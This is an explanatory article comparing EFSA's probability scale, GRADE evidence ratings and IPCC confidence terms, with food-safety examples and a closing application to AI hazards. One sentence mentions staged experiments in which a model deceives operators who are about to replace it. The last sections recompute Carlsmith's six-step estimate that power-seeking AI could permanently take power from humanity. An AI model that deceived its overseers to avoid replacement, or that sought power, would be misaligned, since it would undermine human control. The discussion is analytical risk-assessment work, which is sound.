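# Food-Safety and Medical Conventions for Stating Uncertainty, and Their Use for AI Hazards

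## What do the two conventions do, and how do they differ from the IPCC's?

A convention for stating uncertainty is an agreed vocabulary, with rules, that scientific advisers use to tell decision-makers how sure they are of a conclusion. Food safety and medicine each have one. Experts at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the agency that gives the European Union scientific advice on food risks, state a probability, often as a range such as 66–90%. In medicine, users of GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) rate how far a body of evidence supports a conclusion, on four levels from high to very low. Either convention might serve for claims about hazards from artificial intelligence (AI), where people must judge outcomes that nobody has yet observed. Climate science has a third convention, and EFSA took much of its own from it.

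### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) define both in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Likelihood expresses probability in seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%), and "likely" means 66–100%. Confidence is a judgement of how valid a finding is, on five levels from very low to very high. IPCC authors base it on how much good and consistent evidence they have (limited, medium or robust) and how much agreement there is (low, medium or high). Mastrandrea and colleagues say that confidence should not be read as a probability. Authors usually give only one of the two, and a likelihood given alone implies high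 or very high confidence. The Sixth Assessment Report kept this approach (Dethier, 2023).

A finding that carries both terms is hard to interpret because readers must combine two judgements whose relation is unclear. One IPCC finding is that an abrupt collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation this century is very unlikely (0–10%), with high confidence. If the confidence were medium instead, the guidance note has no rule for whether readers should widen the 0–10% range or keep it and trust it less. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) showed such combinations to experts who were writing for the IPCC. The experts gave wider probability intervals when the likelihood term came with medium confidence than when it came with high confidence. They therefore let confidence change the probability, which is hard to reconcile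 with the instruction to keep the two separate. Kause and colleagues also cite interviews in which some IPCC authors treated the scales as interchangeable, while others took confidence to be a separate judgement about the quality of the likelihood estimate.

One proposed fix is to attach confidence to the probability range. Authors could then report 0–10% with medium confidence and 0–33% with high confidence for the same outcome without contradiction, because a wider range is easier to support. The scheme is still disputed. A critic has recommended against adopting it, while Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) defend it in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*.

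### EFSA's single probability

EFSA's panels assess food additives, pesticides, animal diseases, plant pests and much else, and the European Commission and the member states then decide what to do. The agency's Scientific Committee published an opinion on uncertainty in dietary exposure in January 2007. In 2013 it took on the job of writing guidance for the whole agency, which it issued in January 2018 after a public consultation and a trial by the panels (EFSA, *Uncertainty in scientific assessments*). *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) gives assessors their working instructions. A longer companion opinion issued at the same time, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), explains the reasons for them. Every EFSA assessment has to follow the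 guidance, although a routine one with nothing unusual about it needs only a brief note.

In the companion opinion, Benford and colleagues argue for stating uncertainty in numbers because people read words such as "low" differently, and experts on one panel can agree on a word while disagreeing about the uncertainty behind it. A phrase like "low uncertainty" also suggests that the uncertainty is too small to affect the decision, which is for the decision-maker to judge. Many decisions depend on comparing quantities. If the estimated exposure to a chemical is 10 and the estimated safe dose is 20, a regulator needs to know the probability that the real exposure exceeds the safe dose.

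An EFSA panel therefore has to state the possible answers and how likely each one is. For instance, it might report a probability of less than 10% that mean exposure to a substance exceeds a given daily amount. Such probabilities are subjective in the sense that each expresses how sure particular experts are at a particular time, given what they know. The experts account for weak studies, conflicting results and missing data by shifting the probability or widening its range. They may grade the evidence to inform their final judgement, but the grade does not replace it. If they cannot quantify a source of uncertainty, they describe it in words beside the probability, which then holds only under their assumptions about that source.

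EFSA adapted its scale from the IPCC's, so it is a revision more than a rival. An earlier EFSA opinion on bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics and can linings, applied the IPCC version as it stood. In that work and in the later trial, experts were sometimes sure that a probability lay above 66% and also sure that it lay below 90%, a judgement that the IPCC's "likely" cannot express because it runs up to 100%. The Scientific Committee therefore made each range end where the next begins. It thought "virtually certain" too strong a term for 99% and chose "almost certain" instead. It also added an entry for experts who can exclude no part of the range from 0 to 100%, whose result EFSA reports as inconclusive. (EFSA's public web page still shows an intermediate version of the scale, with seven ranges where the final one has nine.)

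A larger change is that EFSA has no separate confidence scale for its conclusions. Benford and colleagues call confidence a partial measure of uncertainty, and they cite the ratings of Mastrandrea and colleagues as a help to experts working towards a probability. But they consider ratings of evidence and agreement insufficient and possibly misleading as a final result. More evidence usually reduces uncertainty, but a new study can also reveal a problem that nobody had considered, which increases uncertainty. Two experiments may provide evidence of the same amount and quality and still yield confidence intervals of different widths. The main objection is that such ratings do not give a decision-maker the range of possible answers and their probabilities.

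The two bodies also differ on when a number is allowed. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, IPCC authors say so in those words and give no likelihood. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid them to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know. Benford and colleagues hold that experts can in principle give a probability for any well-defined question, meaning one that a real or imaginary study would settle. Thin evidence is then a reason to give a wide range. If there is no evidence at all, Benford and colleagues allow neither a probability nor a scientific conclusion.

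### GRADE's rating of the evidence

GRADE began in 2000 as an informal collaboration of people who wanted to fix the shortcomings of grading systems in health care, including the confusion caused by having several in use. Membership of the working group is open, and a committee of up to twelve has steered it since 2013. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations from over 20 countries use or endorse the approach.

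GRADE is used mainly by authors of systematic reviews and panels that write clinical guidelines. For example, a panel might have to decide whether to recommend a new blood thinner for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The panel chooses the outcomes that matter, gathers the studies on each, and rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. These ratings are based on a fixed list of considerations, such as bias in the studies and differences between the patients studied and those the recommendation is meant for. After rating the evidence, the panel weighs benefits against harms and costs and issues a recommendation, which may be strong or conditional. The panel thus judges how far the evidence can be trusted separately from what should be done.

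The GRADE Working Group defines certainty of evidence as the certainty that a true effect lies on one side of some threshold, or within some range. This is closer to EFSA's approach than the wording of GRADE's four levels suggests, because an EFSA panel also states how sure it is that a quantity exceeds a value or lies in a range. But the GRADE levels have no percentages attached. The quantity is also usually the effect of a treatment, such as the number of strokes it prevents per thousand patients, and a rating of that effect is not the probability that a given event will happen. High certainty also doesn't imply a large effect, since a panel can be highly certain that a drug makes no difference.

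### A probability or a rating

Suppose that, for the chemical with an estimated exposure of 10 and a safe dose of 20, the exposure estimate comes from a handful of old measurements in one country. An EFSA panel would allow for the poor data when judging how probable it is that exposure exceeds 20, and might settle on 10–33%. A panel applying GRADE's approach would leave the estimate at 10 and rate the certainty as low. (Both results are invented for illustration.) A regulator can weigh the EFSA panel's probability against the cost of a ban, but would have to guess from the GRADE rating how likely exposure is to exceed the safe dose. Benford and colleagues argue that any decision requires such a guess, and that the assessors are better placed to make it because they know the weaknesses of the data.

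EFSA's approach has a drawback too. A second panel with excellent data, assessing an exposure that really is close to the limit, could report the same 10–33%, and only the accompanying text would distinguish the two cases. In climate science, for example, the IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave 1.5 to 4.5°C as the likely range for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and its 2013 report gave the same range with far more research behind it. A reader who saw only the range and its probability would not know that the evidence had grown. This is a good reason to report the state of the evidence as well, and it is part of why Bradley and colleagues want decision-makers to be able to use confidence judgements.

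Under EFSA's convention, experts who doubt their own probability should give a wider range, so a panel with little data might report 10–66% where a better-informed one reports 10–33%. A wide range conveys some of what a confidence rating would, but it can have several causes, and the regulator still has to read the text to find out whether more research would narrow it.

### Evidence about AI hazards

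Assessors of AI hazards have roughly six kinds of evidence to work with:

- Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software.
- In staged experiments on model behaviour, researchers put a model into an invented situation, for instance one in which its operators are about to replace it, and watch whether it deceives them.
- An uplift trial compares people's success at a task with and without help from an AI system.
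- Incidents are cases in which a system, in use or under test, caused harm or went beyond the limits its operators had set.
- Risk models break a route to disaster into steps and estimate the probability or size of each.
- Expert forecasts are the probabilities that informed people give when asked about a future event.

None of these is a direct observation of the catastrophe. No AI system has caused one, so researchers cannot calculate its frequency from past cases. Nobody can run the decisive experiment either, because it would cause the harm. Much of the concern is about systems more capable than today's, which researchers cannot yet test. The years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that one is unlikely, because both the systems and their uses keep changing.

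Assessors observe only indirect evidence of the outcome they care about. A model that can exploit a software flaw in a test may never have an operator who wants it to, and a model that deceives in a staged setting may behave differently outside it. Participants in an uplift trial work on harmless substitutes for the dangerous task. Incidents are real events, but those so far have been much smaller than the disasters in question, and extrapolating from small to large is itself uncertain. Risk models and forecasts do address catastrophes directly, but they rely on judgement to do so. They are also less independent than a list of six sources suggests, because the people who produce them have read the same test results, so six sources that agree may amount to only two or three independent ones.

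The three conventions treat this kind of evidence differently. Where the evidence is limited and experts disagree, as they often do about AI catastrophe, IPCC authors would describe the evidence and the disagreement without giving a likelihood. GRADE users would probably give a low rating, mainly because what researchers studied is far from what the claim is about. An EFSA panel would first ask for a more precise question. No study could settle whether "AI is dangerous", but one could settle whether "an AI system will cause at least a thousand deaths before 2035", given an agreed rule for attributing deaths. The panel would try to give a probability for the second claim, even if the range was wide.

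## How does the European Food Safety Authority turn expert judgement into a probability range?

EFSA's experts start with a precise question, because a probability is useless if people disagree about what it refers to. They then list the ways their answer could be wrong, judge how much these matter, and choose a probability range. Normally a working group of specialists does this, and a standing panel then reviews the result and takes responsibility for it.

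Experts use the full procedure for problems that have no standard method. Many pesticides and additives go through a fixed routine that already accounts for ordinary uncertainty, for example by applying a default factor of 100 for differences between animals and people and among people. In those cases the experts look only for problems the routine does not cover. In an emergency they may judge all the uncertainties in one step, provided their conclusion allows for the haste.

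### Defining the question

A question is well defined if some study would settle it, and according to Benford and colleagues the study need not be feasible. For example, the mean body weight of all European Union residents at a given moment is a definite quantity, even though nobody could weigh them all at once. The question should specify what the assessors would measure, in which population or place, at what time and under what conditions.

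Benford and colleagues advise assessors to check the question word by word and replace vague words such as "high", as well as words such as "safe" and "negligible", which imply a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Properties such as genotoxicity (the ability to damage genetic material) are hard to define by a single measurement, so assessors can define them by the tests and criteria in legislation or official guidance.

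Experts can turn any well-defined conclusion into a yes/no question and give a probability that the answer is yes, even if they reached the conclusion by reading and argument, without any calculation.

### Listing what could be wrong

Next, the assessors look for sources of uncertainty in their evidence and methods. Benford and colleagues list common types. For evidence, these include inaccurate measurements, small samples, missing studies and extrapolation from one setting to another. For methods, they include factors that a model leaves out, fixed values used in place of uncertain ones, and links between uncertainties that the assessors have treated as separate. Assessors should not spend long deciding which type a problem belongs to, since the list is only meant to help them find problems.

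They then rank the uncertainties by how large each one is and how much it affects the answer. A very uncertain number gets low priority if it hardly changes the result. They also decide whether to judge everything together or split the problem into parts, such as how toxic a chemical is and how much of it people eat. Splitting takes more work, but calculation combines the parts more reliably than experts can in their heads.

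### Eliciting the judgements

When suitable data exist, assessors should start with a statistical analysis. For example, they might take a 95% confidence interval and check whether faults in the data call for a wider interval or a lower probability. If not, they can judge that the true value lies in that interval with 95% probability. But choosing the data and the statistical model also takes judgement, and many questions have no suitable data.

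EFSA offers several ways to obtain expert judgements, which differ mainly in effort. Formal expert knowledge elicitation is a structured procedure, led by someone trained in it. It aims to limit known biases such as overconfidence, but takes considerable time and money. A semi-formal version is shorter. Working groups can also make simpler group judgements in their ordinary meetings, and sometimes a single expert makes the judgement. Benford and colleagues recommend first using a quick method to find the uncertainties that matter most, then using the formal procedure only for those.

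Whatever the method, the organisers choose people with the right expertise, give them basic training in probability, and have them review the evidence before they answer. The published record includes the experts' names, judgements and reasoning, but not who said what.

Experts who first grade the evidence in words, for instance on its relevance, reliability and consistency, should not use a fixed table to combine those grades into an overall score unless they can justify that table.

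### The approximate probability scale

Experts who cannot give an exact probability can choose from EFSA's approximate probability scale.

| Term | Probability range |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 0–1% |
| Extremely unlikely | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–10% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 66–90% |
| Very likely | 90–95% |
| Extremely likely | 95–99% |
| Almost certain | 99–100% |
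| *Additional option:* more likely than not | above 50% |
| *Additional option:* inconclusive, cannot conclude or unknown | 0–100% |

Experts must choose by the numbers and add the words afterwards. In print, the range always goes beside the term, as in "likely (66–90% probability)", and nobody may attach the term to a different range. (What readers make of such wording is a separate problem.)

The nine ranges are provided for convenience, and experts may use others. Someone who cannot choose between "likely" and "very likely" can merge them and report 66–95%. Someone who is very unsure can start with the whole scale, from 0 to 100%, and rule out the ranges that are not credible given the evidence. If they cannot rule out any range, the result is inconclusive. An inconclusive result differs from "about as likely as not", which requires evidence because it excludes everything below 33% and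 above 66%.

"Inconclusive" in an EFSA opinion can also mean that the panel was not certain enough to give a plain verdict such as "safe", which some laws require with no probability attached. In these cases, assessors and decision-makers need to agree on how close to 0 or 100% the probability must be to count as practically certain. If they agreed on 95%, a panel that was 85% sure would report that it could not conclude, even though it knew a good deal. Readers therefore need to check which meaning of "inconclusive" the panel intends.

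Experts use the scale to express how sure they are, and they must not use it for how often something happens in a population. If a survey establishes that 3% of children eat more of a substance than they should, it would be wrong to call this "extremely unlikely", since it is certainly happening to some children. But the experts could use the scale for the probability that the true share is above 5%.

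### What the range means

The probabilities in a range such as 10–33% describe the experts' own uncertainty, so there is no true value for the range to contain. As Benford and colleagues define it, the range means that the experts judge their probability would fall between 10 and 33% if they took more time to work it out precisely.

By this definition, a narrow range need not mean strong evidence, because more time to think doesn't add data. A group with very little evidence might think hard and settle on exactly 50%, and a new study a month later might move it to 90% without showing that the earlier judgement was a mistake. But experts should also widen a range when they doubt it, so its width in practice probably reflects both unfinished thinking and weak evidence.

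### Overall uncertainty and what stays unquantified

Finally, the experts must account for every uncertainty on their list. If they judged all the uncertainties together, they have already done so. If they calculated a probability from separate parts, they must still allow for whatever the calculation left out, such as doubts about the model. They can use judgement to adjust the calculated result, or judge the remaining uncertainties separately and combine that judgement with the result by calculation.

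Where the experts cannot include an uncertainty even roughly, they must state what they assume about it. If they don't, they will usually have assumed that it has no effect. According to EFSA's training page *Reporting uncertainty analysis*, they should also explain where the uncertainty arises, what causes it, how it affects the assessment, why it is hard to quantify and what might reduce it.

When experts leave an uncertainty out of the probability, they must not say how large or how likely its effect is, even in words such as "minor" or "negligible". Benford and colleagues reason that experts who can call an uncertainty minor evidently know something about its size, and should include it in the probability. Every assessment leaves out unknown unknowns, meaning problems that nobody has thought of, and panels need not repeat this each time.

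### Is atypical scrapie contagious?

Atypical scrapie is a brain disease of sheep and goats, related to BSE ("mad cow disease"). From July 2013, EU law required two years of extra testing in any flock with a confirmed case. The European Commission was preparing to end this rule and asked EFSA whether the test results gave any evidence that the disease is contagious. To answer this from the data, Arnold, Ru and colleagues (2021), in *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, asked whether the disease was more common in affected flocks than in the general sheep population, and whether the test results looked more like simulations of a contagious disease or of a non-contagious one.

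In 742 affected sheep flocks, tests on 41,860 animals had found 35 further cases. After adjustment for whether the sheep had been slaughtered for food, the disease was 1.56 times as common in these flocks as in others (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 2.51), so chance could explain the difference. For the simulation, Arnold and colleagues used the 375 flocks with enough data, which had 28 further cases. They ran the model 10,000 times assuming the disease was contagious and 10,000 times assuming it was not, and counted how often the result came within 15 cases of that number. It did so in 15.8% of the non-contagious runs and 1.3% of the contagious ones.

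Of the 1,710 close matches, 1,578 came from the version of the simulation in which the disease is non-contagious, so someone who started from even odds and fully trusted the simulation would put the probability that the disease is non-contagious at about 92%. Arnold and colleagues, who found no new evidence of natural transmission between animals, were much more cautious and considered it "more likely (subjective probability range 50–66%)" that the disease is non-contagious than contagious.

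They had good reasons to be cautious. The data did not include the animals' genes, which affect susceptibility, and the model treated all sheep as equally susceptible. The testing probably missed more than half of the infected sheep. The researchers' measure of fit between model and data could also have favoured one version. A 50–66% probability that the disease is not contagious allows for these weaknesses and leaves a 34–50% probability that it is, which matters to anyone deciding whether to stop the tests.

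The phrase "more likely" is less precise than the range it describes, 50–66%. That range is not one of the scale's nine, which is allowed, but the phrase is very close to the scale's "more likely than not", which covers everything above 50%. Anyone who repeated the phrase without the range would lose the upper limit of 66%. The report also states that in flocks of fewer than 500 animals the tests would be "extremely unlikely (1–5%)" to detect a further case if there was one. This is close to a statement about how often a testing programme succeeds, and the scale is not meant for such statements.

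### Could gelatine from bones spread BSE?

*BSE risk posed by ruminant collagen and gelatine derived from bones* (Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues, 2024) addresses a question that took more steps to answer. International standards were moving towards treating all cattle gelatine as safe, and the Commission wanted to know the risk if the EU dropped its own restrictions on bones from cattle, sheep and goats.

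The experts modelled a deliberately bad case. All the bones of one visibly sick animal, with brain and spinal cord still attached, go into a small batch of gelatine, which then supplies all the protein in the compound feed given to livestock. They ran the model 50,000 times to allow for uncertain inputs. The share of runs with less than one expected new case depended heavily on the infected animal:

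| Source of the infection | Less than one new case in cattle | Less than one new case in sheep and goats |
|---|---|---|
| One infected cow | 87% of runs | 96% of runs |
| One infected sheep | 7.9% of runs | 25% of runs |

Yet Koutsoumanis and colleagues concluded that the probability that eating such gelatine would cause no new case in cattle, sheep or goats is "99%–100% (almost certain)".

The figures are compatible because the model assumes that animals eat an infected batch, whereas the conclusion also accounts for how unlikely that is. Manufacturers do not currently make gelatine from the bones of sheep or goats, and there is no evidence that classical BSE is circulating in those animals. Gelatine is also too expensive to use as a protein feed. However, the experts considered it plausible that an undetected infected cow had entered European gelatine production in 2023, because an earlier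 estimate was that surveillance missed about 11 infected cattle a year. The working group weighed all this and settled on the final range by consensus, rather than by multiplying probabilities for each step.

The conclusion depends on current practice and on how rare BSE now is, and the experts say it needs review if either changes. They do not say what period it covers. By EFSA's own standard, the question could have been more precise, because "no new case" is a much stronger claim about the next twenty years than about the next year.

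The opinion contains no probability that people will fall ill. The experts estimated how much infectious material a person might eat. However, a biological barrier makes it harder for BSE to infect people than cattle, and nobody has measured how much harder. The experts described exposure through injections, implants and cosmetics without quantifying it, and recommended a separate assessment. The Commission had agreed in advance that the work would cover only human exposure, not the risk of disease. Even so, Koutsoumanis and colleagues judge the size of the barrier when they call it "substantial". Under the rule about unquantified uncertainties, experts who can make such a judgement should try to give at least a rough range.

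### Objections to putting numbers on judgement

Benford and colleagues list and answer 26 objections that EFSA collected from its public consultation, its trial and the academic literature. Several of these are that expert probabilities are subjective, or that there are too few data or too many uncertainties to produce them. Benford and colleagues reply that judgement enters every assessment, and that experts who draw any conclusion have already made a judgement about all the uncertainties they know of. This is true even when the evidence is weak. A panel that calls a substance harmless on the basis of two poor studies has judged how misleading those studies might be, and stating a probability makes that judgement visible. But the reply applies only to experts who draw a conclusion, and they might do better not to draw one.

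Another complaint is that such probabilities are guesswork, distorted by psychological biases. The reply is that EFSA's experts must base them on documented evidence and reasoning, and that its elicitation methods are designed to counter the biases. This reply is weaker when there is little evidence, because a judgement can still be a guess even if outsiders can inspect the reasoning behind it. It is also hard to test whether the methods make experts more accurate about rare events, since there are few outcomes to check their judgements against.

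Benford and colleagues say that experts who find numbers too precise can give a range and widen it until it fits what they believe. This works even when almost nothing is known, but a regulator can do little with a range as wide as 5–90%.

Some scientists prefer to handle uncertainty by making cautious assumptions, as in the gelatine model. Benford and colleagues point out that a cautious assumption combines two judgements: how probable it is that the assumption is valid, and whether that probability is good enough. Experts should make the first judgement openly and leave the second to decision-makers. This argument also holds when evidence is thin, because a "worst case" chosen in ignorance may not be the worst.

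The most fundamental criticism on the list comes from Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher outside EFSA. He draws on the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainties that are by definition unquantifiable. Benford and colleagues reply that they use subjective probability, which Knight also recognised. Their reply shows that experts can state a probability, but not that it deserves much weight. Stirling's criticism is strongest where the figure rests on little more than an afternoon's discussion.

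Stirling also argues that nobody can give probabilities without knowing all the possible outcomes. Benford and colleagues answer that experts don't need to know them all if the question is well defined. Arnold and colleagues, for instance, could judge whether scrapie is contagious without naming every other possible cause. However, Benford and colleagues warn that people tend to underestimate the probability of unstated alternatives. This matters most for unfamiliar hazards. Experts could give a probability that an AI system will cause a thousand deaths by a given date without listing the ways it might happen, but they would probably give too little weight to ways that no one has yet described.

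Benford and colleagues ask for "at least some relevant evidence" before experts give a probability, but they don't say how much is enough or how closely it must bear on the question. The striking-out procedure provides a workable test. A group can report a probability range if it can exclude part of the scale and say which evidence rules that part out. Otherwise, it should report that the result is inconclusive.

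## How are several uncertain steps combined into one probability?

EFSA's gelatine experts settled on their range by discussion, but assessors can also give each step its own probability and calculate the combined probability. They must then allow for dependence. Two uncertainties are dependent if learning more about one would change what the experts think about the other. For example, experts who got better data on the toxicity of one chemical would also learn something about a closely related chemical. Benford and colleagues want assessors to always check for dependence, because it can change a conclusion considerably.

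### Probability bounds analysis

A probability bound is an approximate probability that an uncertain quantity exceeds a stated value or lies in a stated range. Probability bounds analysis combines several of these into one. In the example that Benford and colleagues give, people's daily intake of a substance is its concentration in a food multiplied by the amount of the food they eat. The experts judge that:

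- the probability that the concentration exceeds 10 mg/kg is less than 10%;
- the probability that consumption exceeds 0.2 kg a day is less than 5%.

Multiplying the two values gives 2 mg a day, and adding the two probabilities gives 15%. The probability that intake exceeds 2 mg a day is therefore less than 15%.

The addition works because intake cannot exceed 2 mg a day if both inputs stay within their values, so at least one of them must be too high. Let A mean that the concentration is above 10 mg/kg and B that consumption is above 0.2 kg a day. Then:

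P(intake above 2 mg) ≤ P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

The formula subtracts P(A and B) because adding P(A) to P(B) counts twice the cases where both inputs are too high. Only this term depends on how the inputs are related. It cannot be negative, so leaving it out can only make the answer larger, and the 15% limit holds whatever that relationship is. Even if the experts knew that the inputs were independent, they could lower the limit only to 14.5%.

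The same rule works for any number of inputs, provided that raising an input always raises the result. For an input with the opposite effect, such as body weight, the experts judge the probability that it is below some value. But the limit soon becomes useless as inputs are added. If each of ten inputs has up to a 10% probability of exceeding its chosen value, the total is 100%, which excludes nothing. Even if the ten were independent, the probability that at least one was too high could be as much as 65%. The rule also doesn't account for the fact that one high input may not matter if the other nine are low. The experts could bring the total down to 10% by choosing higher values that each input has only a 1% probability of exceeding, but the result would then apply to a much higher intake.

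An example about melamine, an industrial chemical found in Chinese milk products, shows how cautious the rule can be. Benford and colleagues considered the worst-case exposure of one-year-olds who eat chocolate made with contaminated milk powder. They combined four inputs, with limits of 3.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 2%, and found a probability of less than 10% that this exposure exceeds 18.8 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. They also ran a full simulation, which required a complete probability distribution for every input. It gave only a 2.5% probability of an exposure above 14.8 mg, so the probability of exceeding 18.8 mg must be well below 10%.

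An upper limit on exposure can settle a decision even if it is too high. The simple calculation showed that melamine exposure was probably below 18.8 mg, which would be enough for a regulator if the tolerable intake were 20 mg. But the tolerable intake was 0.5 mg, and the calculation did not show whether exposure was below that. The simulation was more useful because its middle estimate of exposure was 21 times the tolerable intake.

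### "And" and "or" models

Many arguments consist of yes/no questions with no quantities to multiply. A logic model sets out how the answers lead to a conclusion. In an "and" model the conclusion is true only if every answer is yes, while in an "or" model one yes is enough. Assessors can combine both types in a tree.

In an invented case from Benford and colleagues, a chemical is hazardous to someone if the body turns it into either of two toxic products and the person also belongs to a certain genetic group. The probabilities are 30% and 20% for the two products and 5% for the genetic group. If the three are independent, the calculation has two steps:

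- The probability of at least one toxic product is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%.
- The probability of a hazard is 0.44 × 0.05 = 2.2%.

If the experts have given ranges, they do the calculation once with all the lower ends and once with all the upper ends.

Without the assumption of independence, the result is much less precise. The probability of at least one toxic product could be from 30%, if the less likely product appears only together with the other, to 50%, if the two never appear together. The probability of a hazard could be from 0%, if people in the genetic group never make the toxic products, to 5%, if they always do.

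### When the dependence is unknown

Suppose a conclusion needs two conditions, with probabilities of 70% and 80%. If the two conditions are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. If they may be dependent, it can be anywhere from 50% to 70%. To see why, imagine 100 equally likely cases, with the first condition holding in 70 and the second in 80. These add up to 150, so both conditions must hold in at least 50 cases. Both can hold in at most 70, because the first holds in only 70.

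The general formula for two conditions, which *Bin-CE*, an article on combining outcomes such as heart attack and stroke in clinical trials, attributes to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, is:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

With more than two conditions, the probability that all of them hold is still at most the smallest of their probabilities. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves that the lower limit for n conditions is the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. The lower limit follows from the addition rule. If two conditions have probabilities of 70% and 80%, they fail with probabilities of 30% and 20%, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 50%, and the probability that both hold is at least 50%.

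Experts often know something about the dependence between two conditions even if they cannot put a number on it. If they are sure that the first condition does not make the second less likely, the range for the joint probability narrows to 56–70%.

More elaborate methods use the same idea. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) describes each poorly known input by a pair of curves that enclose every probability distribution compatible with the data. The method divides the inputs into slices and finds the lowest and highest result for each combination of slices. If the dependence between the inputs is unknown, a computer searches every way of distributing probability over these combinations that is consistent with what is known about each input separately. In Iskandar's illustrative model, analyses that ignored or simplified dependence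 gave too narrow a range of plausible outcomes. He notes that such work often assumes independence and rarely examines that assumption, although two inputs may well come from the same study or the same experts.

### Chained probabilities

Experts can avoid the problem by asking how probable the second condition is if the first one holds. This is a conditional probability, and multiplying by it is correct whatever the dependence:

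P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

In the example with 70% and 80%, a joint probability of 50% means that the second condition has a 71% probability if the first holds, and a joint probability of 70% means that the second is certain if the first holds. The conditional probability therefore already includes the experts' judgement about the dependence. With more steps, each probability must assume that all the earlier steps have happened. For dependent questions, Benford and colleagues recommend either using conditional probabilities in this way or judging the combined answer directly.

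### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes a well-known argument of this form about whether AI systems could permanently take power from humanity by 2070. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, make plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. The table lists the argument's six steps, each conditional on the ones before it, with the range on EFSA's scale that contains Carlsmith's probability for each step. The last row merges two ranges because its figure, 95%, is the boundary between them.

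| Step | Carlsmith's probability | EFSA range |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 33–66% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 66–90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 33–66% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 33–66% |
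| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 33–66% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 90–99% |

His figures multiply to 5.1%, which he reports as about 5%. The ends of the EFSA ranges give:

- Lower end: 0.33 × 0.66 × 0.33 × 0.33 × 0.33 × 0.90 = 0.7%
- Upper end: 0.66 × 0.90 × 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.99 = 17%

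This shows how the arithmetic works and is not a current forecast. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

The upper end depends heavily on where EFSA drew its boundaries. Two of Carlsmith's steps have a probability of 65%, one point below the top of the 33–66% range. Someone unsure whether each probability is above or below 66% could use 33–90% for both, which would raise the upper end from 17% to 31%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. A panel using EFSA's method would choose each range to reflect its own uncertainty, whereas the table uses the EFSA range that contains each of Carlsmith's single figures.

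Getting 0.7% or 17% also requires every step to be at the same end of its range. That would be unlikely if the errors in the six judgements were unrelated, since some would cancel out. But one person's general optimism or pessimism about AI could push all six in the same direction. Conditional probabilities don't correct for these shared errors, because they only account for dependence between the events. Carlsmith found that drawing random values for the steps narrowed his range, though he warned that the method missed some correlations.

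### Mistakes with chained probabilities

Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth step is the probability given that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Without that condition, the probability is much lower. If the fifth step could happen only by way of the first four, its probability would be 5.4%, the product of the first five figures. Converting each figure this way and then multiplying the results would count the early steps several times and give about 0.003%, which is nearly two thousand times too low.

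The opposite mistake is to treat the six figures as separate probabilities with unknown dependence. The formula for several conditions would then give a range from 0 to 40%. A published list of step probabilities is therefore of little use without the assumptions behind each one.

Even experts who know they should estimate each step as if the earlier ones had come true may find this hard to do. Carlsmith warns that people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so may give later steps too low a probability. People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the combined probability. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, but ten at 99% multiply to 90%, and few people can reliably tell 90% from 99%. However, when an argument has few steps, people can overlook how many things must be true for it to hold.

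As a partial check, Carlsmith restated his argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak support for the estimate, because he deliberately made the two versions agree. Replacing each of the three probabilities with the EFSA range that contains it gives 1.1–14%, somewhat narrower than the 0.7–17% from the six-step version.

### Is a range of 0.7–17% any use?

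The upper end is 24 times the lower end, and the range overlaps four of the nine categories on EFSA's scale, from "almost impossible" to "unlikely". Whether that is precise enough depends on the decision. A government that would act on any probability above 0.1% could act at once, since the whole range is higher. One that would act only above 20% could decline, at least for this route to catastrophe. A 5% threshold falls inside the range, so the range would not settle whether to act. (All three thresholds are invented.)

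Carlsmith points out that AI systems could seize power even if some of his steps turned out to be false, for instance if someone built them out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. His figures are therefore a minimum for catastrophes of this kind. For the broader question of whether AI will take power from humanity, 0.7% would still serve as a lower end, but the probability could be higher than 17%. A full logic model would need an "or" joining this route to the others, and experts would have to estimate the probability of routes nobody has described.

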